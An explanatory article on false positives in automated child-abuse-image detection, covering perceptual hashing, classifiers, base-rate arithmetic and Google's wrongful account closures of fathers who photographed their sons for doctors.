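# False positives in automated enforcement systems that carry severe sanctions

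## From matching known images to judging new ones

Automated enforcement systems are computer programs that search large numbers of files, messages, accounts or payments for signs of rule-breaking and trigger a consequence when they find one. Photo services, social networks, benefit agencies and schools all run them. A flag is the system's output indicating that an item, account or person may have broken a rule, and a sanction is whatever happens as a result. A false positive is a flag on something or someone that did not break the rule in question. Many false positives do little harm, as when a spam filter hides an email and the recipient retrieves it. The harm is greater when a false positive closes an account that holds years of mail and photographs, starts a police investigation, or brings armed officers to a school.

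Much of the experience with such systems comes from the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of a child being sexually abused or exploited. The first programs recognised pictures that somebody had already examined and found illegal. Later programs judge pictures nobody has examined, and a flag from one of these is much weaker evidence.

### Fingerprints of known files

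A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Hash matching compares this code with a list of codes from known illegal files. Older hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, are exact, meaning that identical files always give identical codes and any change gives a quite different one. Altering a single pixel is enough, according to Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator. An exact match is therefore about as close to certainty as this field gets, but exact matching is very easy to evade. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry note that offenders often add text or watermarks to illegal images or convert them to another format, and that ordinary sharing services do the same as a by-product.

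A perceptual hash gets round this by coding what the picture looks like. In Ofcom's simplified example, the program turns a photograph grey and shrinks it, which removes colour and fine detail. It then divides the picture into a five-by-five grid, averages the brightness within each square, and writes a 1 or a 0 depending on how that square compares with the average of all 25. These digits, in order, form the code. If somebody saves the photograph at lower quality, one borderline square may flip, so that the old and new codes differ in one place out of 25, whereas an unrelated photograph would differ in about half of them. The number of differing places is the distance between the two codes. The system's operator picks a distance below which two pictures count as the same.

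Real systems follow this plan with longer codes. PDQ, which Facebook released publicly in 2019 (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*), produces a code of 256 ones and zeros. The program shrinks the picture by averaging, breaks it into wave patterns of light and dark, and records whether each of 256 patterns is stronger than the median. Dalins and colleagues explain that the codes of two unrelated images differ in 128 places on average. PDQ's developers treat two images as a confident match if their codes differ in 30 places or fewer.

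Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash. The company's research arm had created it, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had developed it further. Microsoft has never disclosed the full method, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps: shrink the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels, cut it into 36 overlapping squares, and store four numbers for each square that describe how sharply the brightness rises and falls across and down it. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255. To compare two pictures, the program subtracts each number in one list from its counterpart in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

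Steinebach knows of no official cut-off for PhotoDNA, so its users have to choose one. In a test on 2,000 similar-looking photographs of cheerleaders, no photograph wrongly matched another at a cut-off of 200, but the program recognised only 85.5% of copies that had lost nine rows and columns of pixels at the edge. At 300 it recognised 99.9% of those copies, but 0.6% of the photographs matched a different picture. Steinebach suggests a cut-off between 150 and 175, but says a service checking billions of images against a long list may need an even lower one. PDQ also misses some altered copies. On some 226,000 images from police cases, Dalins and colleagues found that it matched 99.96% of copies in a new format but missed slightly more than half of those with a large opaque watermark.

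A picture matches when its code corresponds to one on a list of known abuse images. The code describes only an arrangement of light and dark, so all the system's information about abuse comes from the list. Microsoft states that PhotoDNA cannot identify a person or an object. Ofcom illustrates the point with hamburgers. Two near-identical pictures of different hamburgers may match, while two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not. Occasionally, two unrelated pictures get the same code, a weakness that later mattered for Apple.

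The main American list belongs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation. Its analysts look at an image or video at least three times before they add its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and at the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. In matching, then, people judge each file beforehand, and the computer only has to recognise it when it turns up again. Outsiders have to take the list largely on trust, because the original files are mostly illegal to possess, and Ofcom concedes that it may be impossible to find out why a given hash is on it.

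### Programs that judge

Matching can't detect a newly taken photograph of abuse because the image isn't yet on any list, and companies gave this as their reason for going further. Google had been using hashes of known images since 2008, according to its *Continuing the fight against child sexual abuse online*. In September 2018, Todorovic and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Using AI to help organizations detect and report child sexual abuse material*, introduced a Google program for images that no one had yet confirmed as CSAM. They argued that old images mostly show past abuse, while new ones may show a child who is still being abused and whom the police could reach. This argument is strong, and the later history of false positives does not refute it.

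The program is a classifier, a model that scores how likely new material is to belong to a forbidden category. Engineers build it from a large set of images that people have labelled as abuse or as harmless. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. The finished model gives each new image a score from 0 to 1, say 0.93. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.9, and the system flags any image that scores higher. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real abuse but also flags more innocent images.

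*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, explains how judging new images differs from matching known ones by using the example of a person who has never seen a dog. That person could tell when the same photograph appeared twice, but to recognise a dog in a new photograph they would need a general idea of what a dog is, and a first attempt (four legs and a tail) would also include horses. A classifier has to judge new photographs in this way. No one has looked at the picture before the classifier scores it, and the score is the first judgement of it.

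The accuracy of that judgement depends on the training examples and on whether the picture contains the information needed to decide. Shenkman and colleagues think such models can do well with things like nudity, blood or distinct objects. They expect poor results where the meaning depends on who shares the picture and why, as with a photograph of baked goods that is innocent in most settings but advertises drugs in a few. A picture of a naked child often doesn't show why it was taken. Jasper (2022), Google's vice-president for trust and safety operations, writes in the company post *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that its classifier does not flag a child playing in the bathtub or the backyard. But fathers who photographed their sons for a doctor still lost their accounts.

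Matching is equally blind to purpose. It matters less there, because an image that analysts have confirmed as CSAM has few innocent uses.

The company presented the classifier in 2018 as an aid to reviewers. Its score put the images most likely to be CSAM at the front of the queue for a person to check. Todorovic and Chaudhuri report that a reviewer could find and act on 700% more CSAM in the same time. This is the company's own figure, and it measures speed, not how many harmless family pictures were in the queue. When real abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

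In 2022 Jasper said that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known CSAM, which leaves about a tenth where the company's own systems and staff had to make the first judgement. NCMEC's file count doesn't show that classifiers play a larger role. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, 48% were unique, but this means they were distinct from the other files in the reports, and a unique image can still have been in circulation for years.

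Whatever the share is, it will probably grow. Under rules that Ofcom finalised in November 2026, large platforms in Britain will have to look for never-before-seen CSAM in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. American law has also moved towards offences that matching known images cannot detect. Since 2024, companies have had to report online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child over the internet for sexual purposes, and much of this happens in conversation. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, up 158% from the previous year.

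### From a flag to the police

US law does not require companies to scan anything. But a company that becomes aware of CSAM must report it (Grimm, 2024, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*), and prompt reporting limits its legal liability. A company in doubt therefore has good reason to report.

By Google's own account, a hash match or classifier score usually flags an image first, and a trained reviewer then looks at it. Jasper writes that reviewers check every new image before Google reports it. It is less clear whether they check known images. Jasper writes that reviewers confirm hash matches too, but in the company's description of its 2008 system, the system removes and reports copies automatically, with no human review. One could defend this because people had already judged the original, but an error in the list or the match would then lead to a removal and a report that nobody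 had checked.

If the reviewer agrees that the image is CSAM, Google removes it, reports it to NCMEC and often suspends the account. In the first half of 2022, Google made over a million reports and suspended about 270,000 accounts. It suspends accounts based on its own finding, without waiting for the police or a court to agree. Users can appeal to a member of Google's child safety team.

The report goes to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998 to receive reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which only about 170,000 came from the public. Just over 300 companies sent the rest, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. Google says a report may include the image itself and details that identify the user. NCMEC works out where the offence seems to have happened and passes the report to police there.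 NCMEC labels a report a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act on, and "informational" if it lacks detail or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported.

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson, who each worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, or its cyber security arm, traced reports through to police investigations in Britain. In 2021 the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and sent 20,038 to local forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. The other four fifths cannot all be counted as false positives, because some were incomplete. Others turned out not to be child abuse, but the paper gives no breakdown. That year police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people for child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children, though the data do not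 show how many of those cases began with a company's report.

### Three kinds of error

Matching known images and judging new ones can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies, but public arguments about "false positives" tend to treat these errors as the same problem.

In the simplest error, the system misclassifies the item. A harmless picture is close enough to a listed one to count as a match, or a classifier gives a high score to a photo of a child on a beach. Better models and stricter thresholds reduce this error, and a reviewer who sees the picture will often catch it.

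In other cases the system classifies the image correctly, but the person is not an abuser. Levy and Robinson describe people who pass on an abuse image in disgust or as a misplaced joke, and they believe that this accounts for many of the reports NCMEC receives. They also describe teenagers who willingly exchange naked pictures of themselves. These images are illegal, but Levy and Robinson insist that the outcome for the teenagers must be very different from that for an offender. Other people receive CSAM without asking for it. The new British rules require platforms to permanently ban any adult they find sharing CSAM, but Martin reports exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, because somebody could send such material to harass the recipient. A more accurate classifier doesn't help any of these people, and neither does a reviewer who checks only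 whether the image meets the legal definition. Someone also has to ask how the person came to have or share the image.

The remaining error lies in the sanction. A score of 0.93 is tentative, and a reviewer's view of a borderline picture may be almost as tentative, but a permanent ban is final. Levy and Robinson recognise this problem in police referrals. They reject systems that would report a user as a probable offender without an image or message to support the account data, because surveillance and arrest need much firmer grounds. They also argue that the several independent checks before a police referral protect people whom someone tries to frame with a false match. That may well be right, but those checks don't protect the user's account, which a company can close after a single check by its own staff. The remedy there is to withhold the sanction, or use one the company can fully undo,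 until the evidence is better.

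## Why an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags

How strongly a flag counts as evidence depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how rare the offence is. If a program wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000, the chance that a flagged picture is innocent can be above 99% when the target is as rare as CSAM is among ordinary uploads. It is easy to overlook this rarity and assume that the chance is only 1 in 1,000.

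### Counting right and wrong flags

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is what matters to someone whose account has been flagged. Three numbers determine it. The base rate is the share of scanned items that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags.

Nobody knows the true base rate of CSAM, but Microsoft's figures give a rough idea. In 2023 the company processed about 11.7 billion items and identified about 32,000 of them as CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That is 2.7 items per million, or one in 370,000.

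Suppose a service scans 10 billion items at this base rate, so that 27,000 of them are CSAM. A classifier with 90% recall flags 24,300 of the 27,000. If it also flags one innocent item in 1,000, it wrongly flags about 10 million, because almost all of the 10 billion items are innocent. Its precision is therefore 0.24%, meaning that about one flag in 412 is correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result without the counting:

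precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all items that the system correctly flags, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds that an item is CSAM are 1 to 370,000. A real violation is 900 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent item (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 411. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the item is still almost certainly innocent.

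For 99% of its flags to be right, the classifier could make only about 245 wrong flags in the 10 billion, a false positive rate of about 1 in 41 million. In the table, recall stays at 90% and only the false positive rate changes.

| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,300 | 10 million | 0.24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24,300 | 100,000 | 20% |
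| 1 in 1 million | 24,300 | 10,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 41 million | 24,300 | about 245 | 99% |

Microsoft's figure may well be too low as a base rate, because it counts only what the company found. Microsoft did not report using classifiers to look for new material, so the count probably misses images that are not on any list. But most of the flags would still be wrong even if the figure were far too low. If CSAM were ten times as common, 2.4% of the flags would be right, and if it were a hundred times as common, about a fifth would be. Half of the flags would be right only if about one item in 900 were CSAM.

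The base rate also differs between services and from year to year, and a detector's precision changes with it. LinkedIn found two such images among some 25 million files from the EU in 2023. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells detection software called Safer to online platforms. *Today, the internet is Safer* (2025) reports that the software processed 112.3 billion files in 2024 and matched just under 2 million to known CSAM, or about 18 per million. *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) gives 415.4 billion files and 1.46 million matches for 2025, or 3.5 per million. At those rates, the imaginary classifier would have been right in about one flag in 60 in 2024 and one in 320 in 2025, without any change to the program.

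### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Strictly speaking, accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, including those on innocent items. The classifier in the example is 99.9% accurate. A useless program that never flags anything would be 99.9997% accurate at the same base rate.

People loosely use "99% accurate" to mean 99% recall, 99% precision or a false positive rate of 1%, which are very different claims. The European Commission confuses the last two when it reports Thorn's statement that its classifier can run at 99% precision and takes this to mean a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 90% recall, both figures could be true only if about a tenth of everything scanned were CSAM.

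Even a figure that clearly refers to precision is of little use unless the developer also gives the share of test pictures that show abuse. Suppose half of them do, and the classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Its precision in the test is then about 99%. On the 10 billion ordinary items, it would wrongly flag 100 million, and about one flag in 4,100 would be right. This gap can arise without any dishonesty, because developers need plenty of positive examples to measure recall, and ordinary uploads contain almost none.

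### PhotoDNA, Facebook's classifier and WhatsApp

Matching known images may meet the 1 in 41 million standard. Levy and Robinson know of large private tests in which PhotoDNA had a false positive rate of about 1 in 50 billion, with recall above 99%, when nobody was trying to fool it. At that rate, a service could scan the 10 billion items five times and expect one wrong match.

Levy and Robinson compare this with a machine-learning system that Facebook built to find abusive accounts (those that send spam, run scams, are fake or have been hijacked). The system uses tens of thousands of features of an account's behaviour and connections, and was not built to find CSAM. At a setting where 95% of its flags were right, it caught 50% of the abusive accounts. Levy and Robinson doubt that a similar system could do as well on child abuse. They also think that no large platform would accept one wrong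 flag in 20, and expect a real system to run at around 99% precision and miss more abuse as a result.

This comparison puts a false positive rate next to a precision, so it understates the difference. About 5% of Facebook's accounts were abusive. By Bayes' rule, the system therefore flagged about one innocent account in 720. Levy and Robinson expect accounts linked to child abuse to be rarer by orders of magnitude. If one account in 10,000 were linked to child abuse (an illustrative figure), a system with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 3.5% instead of 95%.

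Hash matching doesn't always come close to the PhotoDNA figure, though. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) estimated how many wrong matches there would be if WhatsApp checked every picture against a list of illegal images. They used 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection, as a stand-in for the illegal images, and compared 500,000 other photographs with them using five perceptual hashes. They scaled the results up to the 4.5 billion pictures sent on WhatsApp each day in 2017, assuming that one in 10,000 was illegal. At the strictest cut-offs they tried, the number of wrong matches ranged from about 1 million a day for PDQ to 175 million for the worst of the five hashes. At the loosest cut-offs, it reached 3.3 billion a day. Although their assumed base rate is about 37 times Microsoft's, PDQ would still produce more than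 two wrong matches for every right one at its strictest cut-off.

PDQ's million wrong matches a day are about 1 in every 4,500 pictures, some 11 million times the rate of 1 in 50 billion. PhotoDNA was not among the five hashes, and four of them produce only 64 numbers or digits, which makes unrelated pictures harder to tell apart. The cut-offs were also very loose. For PDQ they were 70, 85 and 90 differing places out of 256, whereas its developers count 30 or fewer as a confident match. Jain and colleagues were mainly studying how offenders could alter a picture to escape detection, which a looser cut-off makes harder.

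A longer list also raises the false positive rate, because the program compares each picture with every entry and each comparison could produce a false match. When Jain and colleagues lengthened the list from 100,000 to 500,000 images, PDQ's false positive rate at the strictest cut-off rose about fivefold, to 0.11%. NCMEC's list is much longer, with more than 12 million hashes.

Levy and Robinson do not say whether the PhotoDNA figure applies to comparing two pictures or to checking one picture against a whole list. If it applies to a single comparison, a picture checked against NCMEC's list could have up to a 1 in 4,100 chance of a false match. PDQ's rate per comparison was about 1 in 450 million, so the gap between PhotoDNA and PDQ would shrink from 11 million-fold to about a hundredfold. The tests are private, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

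The WhatsApp estimates may not carry over to other pictures. Jain and colleagues argue that they do, because distances between hashes were similar in a second collection, but they sampled at most a million pairs for each hash. That is too few to measure the rate of an event that happens once in 450 million pairs. Their numbers are more useful as a warning about loose cut-offs and long lists than as a forecast for WhatsApp.

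### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for classifiers are harder to interpret than those for hashes. One careful test concerns an easier task, deciding whether a picture contains a child at all. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines ways to remove pictures of children from the collections that developers use to train image generators. The researchers tried more than twenty methods, according to CISPA, a German research centre for information security. On a set of captioned pictures, the best method that used both picture and caption found 93.9% of the pictures with children. It also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children, and only 35.2% of the pictures it flagged contained a child.

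Most of these flags were wrong, even though the three percentages imply that children were common in the set, appearing in about one picture in six. A false positive rate of 35% may be tolerable for this purpose, because the developer loses one training picture for each wrong flag, but it would be unworkable in an enforcement system.

In 2025, Thorn's deployed classifiers flagged 3.84 million files as possible new CSAM, about one file in 108,000. If they scanned all 415.4 billion files, their false positive rate can't have been higher than that, which is at least a hundred times lower than the imaginary classifier's. But Thorn doesn't say how many files the classifiers scanned or how many flags were correct. If customers ran them on only a small part of the total, the false positive rate could be much higher.

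Google's figures allow a rough guess at the share of flags that are right. Google said in 2022 that about a tenth of the imagery it reported had not matched known CSAM. If the files of Thorn's customers had the same mix, there would be about 160,000 new images alongside the 1.46 million known matches, and only about 4% of the 3.84 million classifier flags would be right. The true share could be much higher, because the customers include generative AI services, where one would expect new material. Both 4% and 90% are plausible, and the published totals are not detailed enough to narrow the range.

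In 2025, the software flagged 1.3 million of 318.6 million lines of text as possible child exploitation, or one in 245, up from about one in 940 in 2024. The change may reflect different customers, different settings or more abuse, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds too many wrong flags can raise the threshold. This works because most innocent pictures score low and most abuse images score high. But the two groups overlap. Some pictures of children at the beach score as high as real abuse, and some abuse images, perhaps dark or oddly framed, score as low as a holiday photograph. Any threshold will therefore put some pictures on the wrong side, and raising it to flag fewer innocent pictures means missing more abuse images.

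In the running example, suppose that a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 but reduces recall from 90% to 60%. Wrong flags fall from 10 million to 100,000, but they still outnumber the 16,200 correct ones, so precision is only about 14%. The system also misses 10,800 of the 27,000 abuse images, up from 2,700. Some of the extra 8,100 may show a child whom the police could have reached.

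A looser cut-off can be just as harmful. When Jain and colleagues relaxed the PDQ cut-off from 70 to 90, their estimate of wrong matches rose from 1 million a day to 1.6 billion. The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a wrong flag does far less harm when it sends a picture to a reviewer than when it closes an account.

Only a better classifier, which separates the two groups of scores more widely, can reduce false positives and false negatives together. Companies that report a lower false positive rate should therefore also report recall, so that readers can tell whether they improved the classifier or only moved the threshold.

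### People who upload thousands of pictures

The rates so far have been per item, but sanctions fall on people, and one wrong flag may be enough to trigger one. If the false positive rate is f and a person uploads n innocent items, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who uploads 100 pictures has a 10% chance of a wrong flag, and a person who uploads 5,000 is almost certain to get one. At 1 in 100,000, a family that uploads 20,000 pictures still has an 18% chance.

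Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 41 million photographs, a service with a million innocent users who each have 20,000 photographs would wrongly flag about 490 people.

In practice, errors are correlated and fall more heavily on some users than others. Someone who photographs landscapes will probably never upload anything that a CSAM classifier scores highly, but the parents of a toddler may have hundreds of pictures of a half-dressed child, and several may resemble images the classifier wrongly flags. An average error rate therefore overstates the risk for most users and understates it, perhaps greatly, for parents.

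### When a second check helps

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that companies rarely act on one score. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that classifiers for new material will always produce significant numbers of false positives, and say that companies usually have people check the flags for that reason. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images online, also supports automated detection. Its *Separating fact from fiction on the technology* calls for human oversight and strong means of redress for false positives, but argues that giving up detection would make it harder to find abuse and protect victims. On this view, the 10 million wrong flags would create work for reviewers, but few would harm anyone.

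Whether that is true depends on the second check. Suppose a second program also catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags one innocent item in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the first program's. If it checked the flagged items, it would keep 21,870 of the correct flags and about 10,000 of the wrong ones, raising precision from 0.24% to 69%.

Suppose instead that the second program learned from the same pictures and tends to make the same mistakes, so that it confirms 90% of the wrong flags as well as 90% of the right ones. Nine million wrong flags remain, and precision is still 0.24%. The two programs' frequent agreement adds no evidence that a flag is right, though it looks reassuring. A second check helps only to the extent that, among items the first check has already flagged, it is more likely to confirm a right flag than a wrong one. The same condition applies when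 a system waits for several matches on one account before it acts.

Human reviewers are much better than a copy of the same program, because they can see at once that many flagged pictures are harmless. But even if they judged 99% of the flagged pictures correctly, they would wrongly confirm about 100,000 of the 10 million and rightly confirm some 24,000, so four out of five confirmed flags would be wrong. In practice, reviewers may do better than 99% on the easy pictures and much worse on those where the picture alone doesn't settle the question.

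The most useful extra evidence therefore comes from outside the image, such as the messages around it or other files on the account that match known CSAM. Independent evidence can also narrow the search before the classifier runs. If it narrowed the search to a group of items in which one in 100 was CSAM, about 90% of the flags from the same classifier, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would be correct.

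## Google and the fathers who photographed their sons for a doctor

In February 2021 Google closed the accounts of two fathers who had photographed their sons' infections for a doctor. Police in each man's city considered evidence beyond the photos and cleared him, but Google never restored either account.

### From the doctor's request to the search warrants

According to the New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco who gave only his first name, noticed one Friday night that his toddler's penis was swollen and sore. He photographed it with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife called a nurse at their health provider to book an emergency appointment for the next morning, by video because it was a Saturday during the pandemic. The nurse asked for photographs in advance, so Mark's wife texted a few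 close-ups from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the provider's messaging system. Mark's hand was visible in one, helping to show the swelling. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared the infection.

Mark's phone had automatically backed up the pictures to Google's servers. Google says it scans files only after an "affirmative action" by the user, but it counts a phone's backup as one. Its classifier for new images flagged the photographs, and a reviewer agreed that they were CSAM. Two days after Mark took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. The notice linked to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse.

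Google also searched the rest of the account, found a video it considered suspect, and reported Mark to NCMEC. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had search warrants for his internet searches, location history, messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored with Google. Mark learned of this only in December 2021, when he received a letter from the police. By then the investigator had closed the case and written in his report that "no crime occurred". The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked.

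A similar case began in Houston a day after Mark's. A pediatrician asked a father named Cassio for pictures of his son's infection. Cassio took them on an Android phone, which backed them up to Google Photos, and sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account. That autumn a detective asked him to come to the police station, where he showed his messages with the pediatrician and was soon cleared.

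Mark appealed to Google again, this time with the police report, and Google refused again. In mid-2022 it told him it was permanently deleting the account. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided it was "probably not worth $7,000". Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* later cited Kashmir Hill, who reported both cases, as saying that neither father had recovered his account, though one had retrieved some of the data that Google had turned over to police.

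### What the reviewers could see

The reviewer was supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes but was looking at the same pictures. Hill saw Mark's photographs and thought the flag understandable, since they were explicit images of a child's genitals. The reason for taking them made them innocent. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about child pornography crimes, told the New York Times that medical images are taken "for nonsexual reasons" and so do not qualify as abuse material. On that view, the flags were false positives.

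Google disagreed. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted pediatricians so that reviewers would recognise medical conditions in photographs, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. But TechSpot's *Google refuses to reinstate account after it flagged medical images* adds that no medical expert reviews individual cases. The absence of a rash was also weak evidence, because the complaint was about swelling. The doctor who made the diagnosis had the parents' description as well as the pictures.

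Lilley also pointed to the video, which dated from six months earlier and showed a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it and could no longer look at it, but he guessed he had filmed his wife and son one morning after they had all slept without pajamas. The warrants concerned "child exploitation videos", so the clip may have mattered as much to the police as the photographs.

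The video is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Google found it by going through everything Mark had stored. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, writes that employees looked at his entire collection of family and friend photos. Any parent of a toddler who has backed up a phone for years will have some pictures that look bad to a stranger who already suspects abuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search like this would find something comparable in half of abusers' accounts and a tenth of innocent parents' accounts. Finding it would then multiply the odds of abuse by five. If one in 20 of the accounts at this stage belonged to an abuser, the share would rise to only about one in five. A reviewer would need to know how often innocent accounts actually contain such a clip, and Google has published nothing on this.

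### The appeals and the police finding

Mark had once worked as an engineer on a large technology company's automated tool for removing videos flagged by users. He knew such systems often have a person check the computer's decisions, and he expected that person to clear things up. He defended the photographs on the appeal form by explaining his son's infection, but he did not know that Google also objected to a video. A few days later, Google told him it would not restore his account and gave no reasons.

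The police had far better evidence than the reviewer because they had the contents of Mark's account and, in Houston, the pediatrician's messages. But their conclusion did not change Google's. When Mark asked the investigator to tell the company that he was innocent, the investigator said Mark would have to talk to Google himself.

In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*, Google promised to reinstate an account "if an error has been made". But a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company stood by both decisions, even though the police had cleared the men.

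This position has some merit. A company may set stricter rules than the criminal law, and a decision that no crime occurred does not oblige it to host the picture. Dave Willner, who has worked on trust and safety at several large technology companies, told the New York Times in a later report, republished by the NZ Herald, that pedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently. That is a fair reason to remove a picture from a server, but it does not explain why the parent should lose his email. Google could also have checked the fathers' explanations against their messages with doctors, which were enough for a detective in Cassio's case.

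Two months after the cases became public, Jasper wrote that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let users submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Mark had already sent Google a police report, so the second change would help only if reviewers gave such documents more weight.

A 2023 case suggests that Google kept the first promise, but that doing so did not help much. A seven-year-old boy in Australia, dared by a classmate, filmed his own bottom and uploaded the video to YouTube from a tablet logged into the account of his mother, Jennifer Watkins. Google's system flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the flag, and Google locked her out of her entire account. This time it told her why: child exploitation. Watkins explained from the start what her son had done and that he had meant no harm, but customer service agents replied that even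 a child's oblivious act broke the rules. Her appeals failed for more than a month. According to the NZ Herald, Google restored the account a day after a New York Times reporter asked about it, and said it understood that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

### How an error came to count as a success

NCMEC said that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to "over 4,260 potential new child victims". According to the New York Times, that number included both Mark's and Cassio's sons. The figure is literally true because it counts "potential" victims, but people quote such totals as a measure of how much good the scanning does, and this one includes two mistakes.

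NCMEC's priorities make it more likely to pass on this kind of mistake. Because most of the 29.3 million reports it received in 2021 concerned images already in circulation, its 40 analysts concentrated on images they had not seen before. That is sensible, but a private family photograph is also new to them, so one that Google's reviewer had wrongly confirmed as abusive looked urgent.

An image that reviewers wrongly confirm as CSAM can also affect later detection, either through NCMEC's hash list or through Google's classifier, which the company trained partly on suspect images from users' accounts. If a medical photograph got onto the list, later copies would count as known CSAM, and a match would look close to certain. There is no evidence that this happened to either father's pictures, and NCMEC checks images repeatedly before listing them to prevent such errors. Mark's wife deleted the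 photographs from her iPhone because she worried that Apple might flag her too.

### Losing everything at once

Mark had used Google since the mid-2000s for his email, calendar, contacts and photographs, including those of his son's first years. His phone plan was with Google Fi, the company's mobile service, so he lost his phone number as well. This locked him out of non-Google accounts too, because many websites confirm a login by sending a code to the user's phone or email address, and he had lost access to both.

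Cassio was buying a house when his email address stopped working. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different one, the broker suspected fraud, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him. Watkins, a medical worker, could not get messages about her shifts or look at her bank statements.

Some of this harm comes from people relying on one company for so much, and Willner called Watkins's trouble a good argument for using several. But Google chose how far the sanction reached. It could have removed the pictures, or stopped Mark from uploading new ones, without cutting off his phone and email. That would also have helped the police investigating him, who spent some time trying to reach him through a phone number and email address that no longer worked.

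### How many others there were

In 2021 Google filed over 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts. These totals don't show how many of the decisions were wrong. If Google was wrong about one disabled account in 1,000, about 270 people lost their accounts by mistake that year, and if it was wrong about one in 100, about 2,700 did.

The two known cases don't show how many other parents were wrongly flagged. Hill found Cassio only because Cassio had written about his experience online. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, thought there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more", and that most people wrongly accused of something so toxic would keep quiet. EFF also noticed that the two flags came within a day of each other. This may be a coincidence, or something may have been wrong with the classifier or the review that week, in which case other parents were probably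 flagged at the same time.

Jasper said Google's false positive rate was "incredibly low" because the company matches images against confirmed CSAM. That may well be true for the roughly 90% of reported imagery that matches known files, but it is little evidence of the error rate for pictures like Mark's, which matched no known file.

Google's later figures don't show how often it wrongly flags accounts either. Its transparency report now gives a total of 360,375 "accounts enforced", which includes accounts the company only restricted, but doesn't give the number of successful appeals alongside it. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) reports that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025. That percentage measures how Google found the material, not whether it identified the material correctly, so the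 fathers' photographs would have counted towards it.

### A developer whose files did contain CSAM

In July 2025 Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, an independent app developer. This time the system had correctly identified child sexual abuse material. Russo was building a program that detects nudity on a user's own device. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public research dataset, into his Google Drive, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. He believed the dataset contained only images of adults.

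NudeNet held more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The 680 were about one in every 1,000 images, so a person could work with the dataset for a long time without seeing any of them.

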